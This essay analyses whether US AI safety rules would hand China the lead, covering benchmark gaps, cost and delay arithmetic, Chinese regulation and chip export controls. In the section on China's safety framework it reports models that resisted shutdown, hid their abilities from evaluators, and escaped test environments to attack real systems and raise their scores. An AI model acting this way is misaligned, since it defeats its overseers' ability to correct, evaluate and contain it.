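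Alexander allowed one exception to his argument. If AI could improve itself extremely quickly, a country six months behind might become hopelessly outclassed overnight. One of Krishnan's readers replied that even then, being first might not be decisive, because a rival only months behind would soon begin its own rapid improvement and might improve faster. The reader thought the leader would have to block the rival somehow, perhaps by buying up the world's AI chips.

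### How far ahead American models are

Whether the United States can keep its lead is easier to test. Abiri relied on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In those ratings, which are now out of date, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

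Several organizations have published newer measurements. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs its own tests, including those in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Stanford University publishes an annual AI Index, whose findings Business Today (2026) reported. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives estimates from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. The latest scores, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, appear in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), in which the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng asks why American models have pulled ahead again.

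| Period | Measured by | American lead in model capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford | 2.7 percent |
| April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months |
| Early December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 18 points (65 against 47) |

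Nobody can convert these percentages directly into months, and a small average gap can hide large differences on particular tasks. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a set of hard science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On hacking problems, DeepSeek's model scored 32 percent and OpenAI's scored 71, and on a private test of software engineering they scored 44 and 78. An average weighted towards exam questions would make the two models look nearly equal.

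CAISI combined its tests using a method from school examinations. It assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty, and estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek V4's odds on a typical task. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only two months.

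CAISI's eight-month figure is better evidence than DeepSeek's two-month figure. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. CAISI isn't disinterested, though. The AI Action Plan calls for it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI.

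The estimates differed most in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing the visible parts of websites. Within a week, British and American officials published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). NIST cautioned that its estimate of Kimi's overall hacking ability came from one 41-task benchmark. Even so, a model can match its rivals at web design and be far behind them at hacking, which matters more for national security.

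The autumn figures also need to be read with care, because the tests changed partway through. On October 9, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Later that month Artificial Analysis made its tests harder, adding real software projects, scientific research tasks and more private questions. A Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world on the old tests fell well down the new list. By early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth. Some of that fall came from the new tests, so it doesn't show that American models suddenly pulled ahead.

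Qi thought the new tests were fairer, because a model's ability to finish long and difficult work now matters more than what it knows. He suspected that the gap really was growing, partly because American companies were using AI to improve AI and partly because they had made their models harder to copy. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months.

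Even estimates of China's lag in months depend on the method. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model seldom exactly matches the score of an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that measuring from the American model just above or just below it makes the lag look too long or too short. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and compare the lines. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, but that comparison includes open-weight models from every country.

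Most of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so they may understate what American developers have. For released models, a reasonable estimate for late 2026 is an American lead of seven to nine months on difficult work, and plausibly less on easier tasks.

Abiri took the shrinking gap as evidence that no lead in AI lasts. He pointed out that knowledge spreads quickly through published models, cheaper training and researchers who change jobs, and that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. American companies have had trouble turning money into a long lead. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, though that figure excludes Chinese government spending.

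Chinese developers soon match any particular American model through imitation, but by then American developers have usually released a better one. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, although Stanford's researchers found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The premise that America can keep a lead is plausible so far, if that means a lead of months. Anthropic believes that stricter chip controls and a crackdown on copying could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months.

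### What a 2 percent cost does to the lead

Alexander compared the 1 to 2 percent he estimated regulation would add to training costs with America's lead in compute, which he put at ten to one over China. If an American developer could afford ten units of compute for each unit its Chinese rival could, a 2 percent increase in its costs would reduce that to about 9.8 units (10 ÷ 1.02).

The table extends the calculation to larger costs. It uses Alexander's estimate that a tenfold advantage in compute equals a lead of one to two years, and assumes that Chinese developers' costs stay the same.

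| Added cost | Compute advantage afterwards | Time lost from the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 9.8-fold | 3 to 6 days |
| 10 percent | 9.1-fold | 15 to 30 days |
| 100 percent | 5-fold | About 4 to 7 months |

Alexander also considered a case in which his cost estimate was ten times too low and there were ten such rules. In that case, shown in the last row, the rules double the cost of training and could eliminate most of the measured lead. A law like SB 53 costs far less, so it doesn't slow developers enough to matter. The competitiveness camp would have a stronger argument against many costly rules combined than against any one of the transparency laws now in force.

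Alexander thought safety laws might even lengthen the American lead, because the security disclosures that SB 53 requires might push companies to make their unreleased models harder for Chinese spies to steal. Krishnan answered that companies already guard models worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress didn't seem to depend on stealing them. He may be right, and the security benefit would then be small, but the burden that the laws place on companies is small too.

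### What a 60 to 90 day wait does to the lead

The 2 percent calculation doesn't cover rules that make developers wait, such as Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Developers can't easily make up lost time by spending more, so the right comparison is between the delay and the American lead in months.

If the wait stopped all progress, 60 to 90 days would use up 29 to 43 percent of a seven-month lead, or 50 to 75 percent of a four-month lead. By Alexander's conversion between compute and time, the wait would do as much damage as raising training costs by 21 to 76 percent. Supporters of Amodei's plan therefore can't defend it by saying that safety rules cost only 1 or 2 percent. Alexander conceded that advocates might one day seek rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, and that Chinese competition would then be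 a relevant objection.

These figures are for a single wait, but three waits of 90 days would add up to nine months, which is the highest recent estimate of the US lead. If developers had to wait after every big advance, the United States could lose its lead within a few generations of models.

The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models while they tested the new one. Lifland expected the rule to delay fully automated AI research by only about two months.

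If regulation slowed American developers, Chinese developers might slow down too. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers stay close to the American frontier partly by distilling American models. If better American models came out later, they would have less to copy. This would protect the American lead only until Chinese developers caught up, because they would then have to make their own advances and an American delay would no longer hold them back.

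Transparency laws therefore don't slow American developers enough to matter, but rules that repeatedly make them wait quite possibly would. People on both sides often argue about "regulation" as if both kinds of rule slowed developers equally.

### When a shorter lead is worth it

A rule can shorten the lead and still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. The premise that leading brings more security than lighter rules cost amounts to a simple inequality. The argument against a rule succeeds only if:

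(added chance that China leads) × (harm if it does) > (catastrophe risk the rule removes) × (harm of a catastrophe)

Nobody knows these four quantities, so the numbers in the next table are invented. They only show how the answer depends on the quantities. Probabilities are in percentage points, and the harm of a catastrophe is set at 100 units.

| Invented case | Added chance that China leads | Harm if it does | Catastrophe risk removed | Left side | Right side | Does the argument against the rule succeed? |
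|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | No |
| Long wait that developers waste | 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Long wait that developers use well | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| The same wait, if a Chinese lead would be much worse | 5 | 50 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |

The reporting law is worthwhile because it barely affects the race, even though it removes only a little risk. Whether the long wait is worthwhile depends on what developers do during it and how bad a Chinese lead would be. People who agree on how long the lead is can therefore still disagree about the rule.

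Participants in the dispute may disagree most about how much harm a Chinese lead would do. Anthropic fears that AI could replace the human police and censors an authoritarian government needs, who have always limited how much it can repress people. Krishnan thought that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, losing the race would make America like Europe, which he considered "not that bad". In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander went further and doubted that even Xi Jinping would bother to oppress anyone once AI had made everything abundant. That argument relies heavily on a dictator's goodwill, and in his later essay on China Alexander himself wrote that he did not want superintelligence to fall into dictators' hands.

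The catastrophe side of the inequality also has to include the risk from Chinese developers. If an American rule lets less careful companies take the lead, it may reduce risk less than it seems to, or even increase it. Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In July 2026, NIST found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than comparable American models. These findings support the competitiveness camp, because they suggest the world may be safer with American companies in the lead.

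Abiri believes that racing makes countries less secure, whoever leads. If Chinese developers can match a dangerous American model within months, he argues, the United States gains a brief advantage and then faces an adversary with the same abilities. This is a good objection to treating speed in itself as a defense. But fast imitation also weakens the case for American rules, because safeguards on American models do little to reduce the dangers of Chinese ones.

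A close race could also make American companies less careful. Anthropic expects that if Chinese developers caught up, American ones would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to intervene. On this view, a comfortable lead lets the US adopt safety rules without falling behind. Members of the AGI-governance camp can therefore share the goal of staying ahead, and treat part of the lead as time to work on safety.

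### Why rapid self-improvement helps both sides

If AI speeds up AI research, each month of delay matters more. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research, roughly the rate at which METR estimated Anthropic was progressing in October 2026. A three-month delay then means losing what would once have been six months of progress. But researchers also have half as long to study each new level of capability before the next one, so mistakes become more likely and harder to correct.

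Both sides of the inequality therefore grow. In the invented case of a long wait that developers use well, the sides were 0.5 and 1. With rapid self-improvement, the wait might add 10 points to the chance that China leads, and the harm of a Chinese lead might rise to 50, which would make the left side 5. If the wait also removed 6 points of catastrophe risk, the right side would be 6. The argument against the rule would still narrowly fail, but slightly different guesses would reverse the result.

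Alexander accused some opponents of safety rules of contradicting themselves by saying that AI is just another technology, so nobody needs to worry about losing control of it, but also that America must avoid even the slightest delay. He answered that a delay of a few months would be decisive only if AI improved itself explosively. In that case, he argued, its developers would have no time to correct it and would probably lose control, so winning the race would do America little good.

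This is a fair reply to anyone who holds both views, but it assumes that AI will either be ordinary or improve itself overnight. The evidence from 2026 suggests something in between, with research moving perhaps twice as fast as before. At that speed, a lead of several months could bring real military and economic advantages, and developers would still have some time to find and fix dangerous behavior. Krishnan, who doubted that AI would improve itself without human help, made a similar point. He listed five uncertainties, including how fast AI will improve and how soon China could catch up, and divided each into four levels, which gave 1,024 possible futures. He found that the same safety rule could be harmless in some of them and disastrous in others.

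## How China regulates its own AI

The argument that regulation helps China assumes that Chinese developers face less delay from their own government than American developers would from theirs. China regulates different kinds of AI through separate laws, regulations and standards rather than a single AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* calls the result a "patchwork", the word American companies use about their own state laws. But one Chinese rule requires companies to pass a government check before they offer a chatbot to the public, which no American law on frontier models does.

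### What a Chinese company has to do

The algorithm registry came first, in March 2022. It covers recommendation algorithms, such as the software that picks the next video in an app. A company whose service could sway public opinion has to tell the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, what its algorithm does and how it has assessed the algorithm's risks. The filing is due within ten working days after the service starts, so the registry alone does not delay a launch.

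The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company to complete a security assessment and a filing if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures don't define the phrase, and almost any public chatbot could fit it. In practice, companies finish both steps before they launch.

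The measures also hold the company responsible for what its model writes, much as a publisher would be. The model's output must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion, harm the nation's image or undermine national unity. If the model produces illegal content, the company must stop that content, retrain the model and report the matter. Inspectors can demand to know where the training data came from and how the company labeled it. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation.

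TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, turned these duties into tests. In its 2024 guidance, it told companies to prepare at least 2,000 questions and have people review a sample of the answers, at least 90 percent of which had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommended one, but companies have good reason to follow it if officials will judge their assessments.

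Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible mark and one in the file's metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) found that enforcement intensified over the following year. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that officials penalized two ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, for labeling violations.

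The Cybersecurity Law amendments of January 2026 added a clause on AI that promises state support for research and better monitoring of risks, but gives developers no new duties. Concordia AI, a Beijing research group, interpreted the clause in its newsletter AI Safety in China as a sign of continued attention from policymakers. The amendments also raised the law's highest fines to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is similar to the maximum penalties in the American frontier laws.

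Rules on AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or a partner, took effect on July 15, 2026. The final version bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A companion service needs a security assessment once it reaches a threshold such as a million registered users, and app stores have to check that it complies. A week before the rules took effect, the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that China's largest developers had begun switching off their AI characters.

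Companies that break Chinese rules can face more than a fine. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down services that haven't completed their filing, especially if they have many users or generate illegal content. It also reports that the founder of Alien Chat, a companion service, is being criminally prosecuted for pornography that the AI generated. By comparison, a developer that violates SB 53 risks a civil penalty.

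### Catastrophic risk is mostly a matter for guidance

Chinese officials and experts write about catastrophic risk, but mainly in non-binding documents. TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's direction. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), even the first version said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The second version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

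The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI's risks. The framework contained more than 30 measures for developers, operators and users, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and operators should log what their systems do.

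TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more specific about the dangers. TC260 wrote that AI had begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that its speed and direction might escape human control. It gave examples of models that had resisted shutdown or hidden their abilities from evaluators. Other models had escaped test environments and attacked real systems to raise their scores, which is very close to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. TC260 also called for research into shared standards for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

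The same framework treats promoting innovation as the first priority and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a framework on AI *anquan* can cover rogue models, illegal speech and a shortage of chips. American readers who count mentions of AI safety in Chinese documents may therefore overestimate how much of the text is about catastrophic risks.

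TC260 presented the framework as a way to build consensus on good practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the committee's guidelines on ethics and safety as non-mandatory. In May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. Developers may hire outside assessors, but China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies, which Amodei has proposed in the United States.

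The table compares China's duties with those in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| Purpose | China | American frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Control political content | Binding | No duty |
| Label AI-generated content | Binding | No duty |
| Check a public service before launch | Binding security assessment and filing | No official approval |
| Assess catastrophic risk | Guidance | Binding for large developers |
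| Report trouble | Binding for illegal content and illegal use | Binding for critical safety incidents |
| Control risks from a model the company uses only internally | Guidance; the 2023 measures don't apply | Large developers must publish their policy |
| Hire an outside auditor | Optional | Illinois only, from 2028 |

Chinese and American AI laws have almost opposite priorities. In China, a chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party can get its developer into trouble even if no one has been hurt, while a model that helps its developer automate AI research falls outside the 2023 measures until the public can use it.

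Chinese law could move closer to American law. In 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape human control, but ranked the danger a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, AI Safety in China reported. By September 2026 the CAC itself was warning about loss of control and AI's use in biology. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, and several groups of legal scholars have written drafts. But observers also expected a comprehensive law in 2024, and China has still not passed one.

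Chinese developers can also take precautions that the law doesn't require. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in autumn 2026 that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that the developer of GLM-5.3 had released the model in stages. These steps are recent, and by Anthropic's count, few leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

### How long approval takes

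The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regularly publishes the number of services that have completed filing. The table combines figures from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). "Registered apps" are products that use a model someone else has already filed, and they go through a lighter process at a local office.

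| Period in 2026 | New filings | Total filings | Newly registered apps | Total registered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July and August | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September and October | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

Officials therefore complete about two filings a day. Filings are getting through, but this rate doesn't show how long a company waits. At 63 filings a month, the average wait could be two weeks with about 30 companies in line, or six months with about 380. The CAC doesn't publish waiting times or the number of services that fail. The total of 1,245 services is also a poor measure of China's strength at the frontier, since only a few of them can be frontier models.

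Individual cases suggest the early delays were long. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to everyone until August 31, when the first approvals came through. The following year, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first review for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months. Both cases are old, and the regulator has had a lot of practice since. But Baidu's five-month wait was longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants American developers to wait.

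While it waited, however, Baidu could keep improving its model and testing it on invited users. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer facing a slow approval loses customers and the experience it would gain from them, but it can still train its next model, whereas Amodei's wait would apply to research itself.

Content rules may still slow research somewhat, because engineers who filter training data for political content or prepare for an assessment have less time for other work. Rohit Krishnan's worry about "coordination friction" in American companies also applies to Chinese ones, though nobody has measured it in either country.

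### Exceptions for the industry

Regulators have loosened several rules that threatened to hold the industry back. The first draft of the 2023 measures covered research as well as public services, and required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text exempted research and required only "effective measures" to improve accuracy. It also provided for "tolerant and cautious" supervision. The final rules on AI companions also softened several requirements, but strengthened protections for children. TC260's latest framework encourages regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision and correct their mistakes.

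Local app registration may be the most useful of these exceptions. It lets a hospital or shop that builds on an approved model avoid the full national filing. Registrations more than tripled between early summer and autumn, which probably reflects growing demand as well as the easier process.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that China's AI rules are more lenient than they look. In her account, they give the public little protection and mainly signal that the state wants the industry to grow. She thinks the leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but at the risk of accidents that stricter regulators might prevent.

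Her account fits the exceptions for research and the lack of binding rules on catastrophic risk. It fits how China treats content less well, since the founder of Alien Chat is facing prosecution and large companies have removed popular features. Chinese regulation seems lenient towards companies that build powerful models and strict towards those whose products embarrass the authorities or harm children.

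### AI Plus and the dispute over AGI

China's leaders have reason to make approval easier because their main AI strategy depends on getting people to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Its targets for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices are more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A slow filing system would hinder this plan more than it would a secret project to build AGI.

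Many observers conclude that Beijing isn't trying to be the first to build AGI. The AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI, and in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that one of the country's top seven officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI in a speech at Davos in 2025. China's official statements can be self-serving, since a country that is behind benefits if the leading country slows down. But the plan directs Chinese ministries and provinces, which makes it better evidence of the government's priorities than a speech to foreigners.

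The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI and that its main problem was getting advanced chips, not money. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba with Meta among the established companies trying to build superintelligence, and cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the primary objective.

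These facts are compatible, because a company can pursue AGI even if its government has other priorities. OpenAI did so for years without a national plan. The AI Plus plan is therefore little reassurance to Americans who fear a Chinese AGI, as long as Liang and his competitors can raise money and get chips. But a company's ambition doesn't show that the state would pool the country's compute for it, as a Chinese Manhattan Project would require.

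Beijing's position may also be changing. In 2025 the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, held its first session on AI since 2018, according to AI Safety in China. A year later, TC260's framework described recursive self-improvement as already under way. Officials who believe that could respond with stricter controls or with a faster national program. Their public reaction to American calls for a slowdown gives little sign of restraint. The foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026).

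### Who carries the lighter burden?

A Chinese developer with a public chatbot has to pass a security assessment, censor the model's answers and label its output. Under SB 53, an American transparency law, a developer can release its model when it likes. Chinese developers therefore do not face less delay than developers under such a law, and Americans who say that publishing safety documents would hand the race to an unregulated China are wrong that China is unregulated.

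The premise is much stronger against a rule that makes developers pause their research. None of China's binding rules limits how soon a developer can use a new model to build a better one, so a US rule of this kind would slow only American developers. The premise is also much stronger against a power to block a developer's internal use of a model, which the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce. China's government could surely stop a company from using a model, but it has no published system for deciding when a model is too dangerous to use.

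Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones under these rules, which the AGI-governance camp can cite as evidence that regulation is compatible with rapid progress. But the rules mostly apply to products, so the example is weak evidence of what would happen if a government slowed research. No one knows how much closer Chinese developers would be without the rules, and they have also had fewer advanced chips. The rules have helped them in one way, by letting officials block foreign chatbots that don't comply.

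The burden can also change faster in China than in the United States. In November 2020 officials halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before its planned listing, and they could restrict an AI developer just as abruptly. Regulators could also let a favored company skip a security assessment without announcing it, whereas Congress would have to change a statute to release American developers from a mandatory wait. Even if Beijing adopted a speed limit like Amodei's, American officials would need a way to check that Chinese developers obeyed it.

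## Chip sales, open models and the size of the American lead

A transparency law might shorten American developers' lead over China by a few days, and a long mandatory wait might shorten it by months. Whether that matters depends partly on what else the government does about the lead. Its strongest tool is control over chip sales. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued in his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), that compute was the only main resource for building frontier models that China seriously lacked. He said China had a deep pool of researchers and had added over ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024.

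### How chip controls work

An export control usually requires a seller to apply for a license, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse. For AI chips, the main test is a score that combines the number of calculations a chip performs per second with their precision. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a densely packed chip needs a license if it scores above 1,600. Nvidia's H200, from 2024, scores about 15,800, and its newer B300 about 60,000.

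The controls also cover the machines and memory that China would need to make such chips itself. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML, which can't legally sell them to China. Chhabra considered controls on machines more durable than controls on chips, because a buyer can stockpile or smuggle chips but can't easily copy a whole production line.

Until November 2026 the rules restricted the sale of chips but not the rental of computing power, so a Chinese company could use American chips in a Malaysian data center without importing any. Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models this way. Smuggling was another way around the rules. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

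### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The first Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands to withhold ASML's best chipmaking machines from China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and many more kinds of machine, and it later tightened the rules. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, including the H20. In 2025 President Trump's officials began requiring a license to sell the H20 there, then agreed to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the sales. Chinese regulators stopped companies from buying it.

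Nvidia also hoped to sell China the B30A, which would have had half the computing power of a B300 at about half the price. Trump refused to allow the sale that November. "We will not let anybody have them other than the United States," he said of the most advanced chips, as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025). A month later he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation older.

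In January 2026 BIS began considering H200 applications case by case. Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing then restricted imports. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping them. She didn't say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

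The day before, BIS had moved to close the rental gap. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their users. Sellers also need licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licenses.

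The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the previous week after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

### The compute projection for 2026

Scott Alexander's claim that chip sales matter far more than safety laws rests on the Institute for Progress report, which projected how many of the chips made in 2026 each country would get. The think tank expected American companies to produce chips with the computing power of 6.89 million B300s, and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. It assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of the American chips that didn't go to China, and allies the rest.

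If no American chips reached China, the United States would therefore get about 5.17 million chips, 31 times China's 167,000. The table shows how smuggling and B30A sales would change that. The chip numbers follow from the report's assumptions.

| What happens in 2026 | Chips China gets | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No sales or smuggling | 167,000 | 31 times |
| No sales, but China smuggles in 4 percent of American output | 443,000 | 11.2 to 11.7 times |
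| Nvidia sells China 26 percent of its planned output | 1.3 million | 3.3 to 4 times |
| Nvidia sells China 45 percent | 2.1 million | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| All American chip companies sell China 45 percent | 3.3 million | None; China gets 1.1 times as many |

The lower figure in each range applies if factories are already at full capacity, so each chip for China is one fewer for everyone else. The higher figure applies if factories can make more. Alexander rounded the smuggling case down to 10 times and said free sales would leave an advantage of about two times.

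Several of these inputs are uncertain. The smuggling rate comes from a single estimate for 2024, and the B30A's specifications from press reports. The projection also covers one year's new chips, not all the chips each country owns. The same report put the existing American advantage in AI supercomputers at about five to one, half the ratio Alexander assumed for total compute.

By Alexander's conversion between compute and time, ending chip smuggling would add 5 to 11 months to the American lead, and selling the B30A freely would remove 8 to 20 months. A law like SB 53 would change the lead by three to six days. The conversion probably exaggerates the effect of chips, since under it an elevenfold compute advantage would give a lead of at least a year, while the measured lead in model capability is seven to nine months. Even if the chip figures are several times too high, chip policy affects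 the lead far more than a transparency law does.

### What happened instead

No one has published a measured ratio for 2026, but the H200 figures allow a rough check. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products in the quarter ending October 25. At $40,000 to $55,000 each, the price range the Institute for Progress cites for 2025, that would be about 44,000 to 60,000 H200s. One B300 is equivalent to 3.8 H200s, so these sales would lower the American advantage only from 11.7 to about 11.3.

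The chips in Hong Kong matter more. They equal about 158,000 B300s, nearly as many as Chinese companies were expected to make all year. If Beijing let them in, the advantage would fall to about 8.4. By Alexander's conversion, that would shorten America's lead by two to three months, about as much as one of Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day waits would if it stopped all progress.

The outcome was therefore much closer to the smuggling case than to free sales. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in a December 2025 commentary that the key question was whether America sold a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. So far China has accepted the smaller number, mainly because of its own government.

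The think tank had instead predicted that any Chinese limits on American chips would be brief or narrow, because Chinese companies needed the compute. The Council on Foreign Relations was more accurate in noting early reports that China might reject the chips. The think tank's follow-up report, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

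The projection also does not account for rented compute. It counts a chip in Malaysia as an ally's, even if ByteDance is using it. These ratios therefore understate China's access, at least before the November rule.

### The arguments for and against selling

Supporters of chip sales think the sales would keep China dependent on American technology, because Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, leaving Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argued that sales take revenue from those chipmakers and fund research into the next generation of American chips, so it objected to the 25 percent fee. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warned that depriving China of chips would push it to make better ones. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026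 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The point about software has some support. Khan and colleagues mention that Beijing made DeepSeek work with chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, and that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run. They accept that a total ban could send more Huawei chips to expert developers, who would help fix the software. But they argue that Beijing is already pushing developers to do this, and that better software won't help much while Huawei can't make enough chips.

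Events in 2026 weakened the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on America. Washington offered the H200, but Beijing limited how many its companies could buy because it wanted them to rely less on America. A country that limits chip purchases to build its own industry won't abandon that industry because American chips are available. Anthropic also notes that China launched its main chip funds and plans years before the 2022 export controls.

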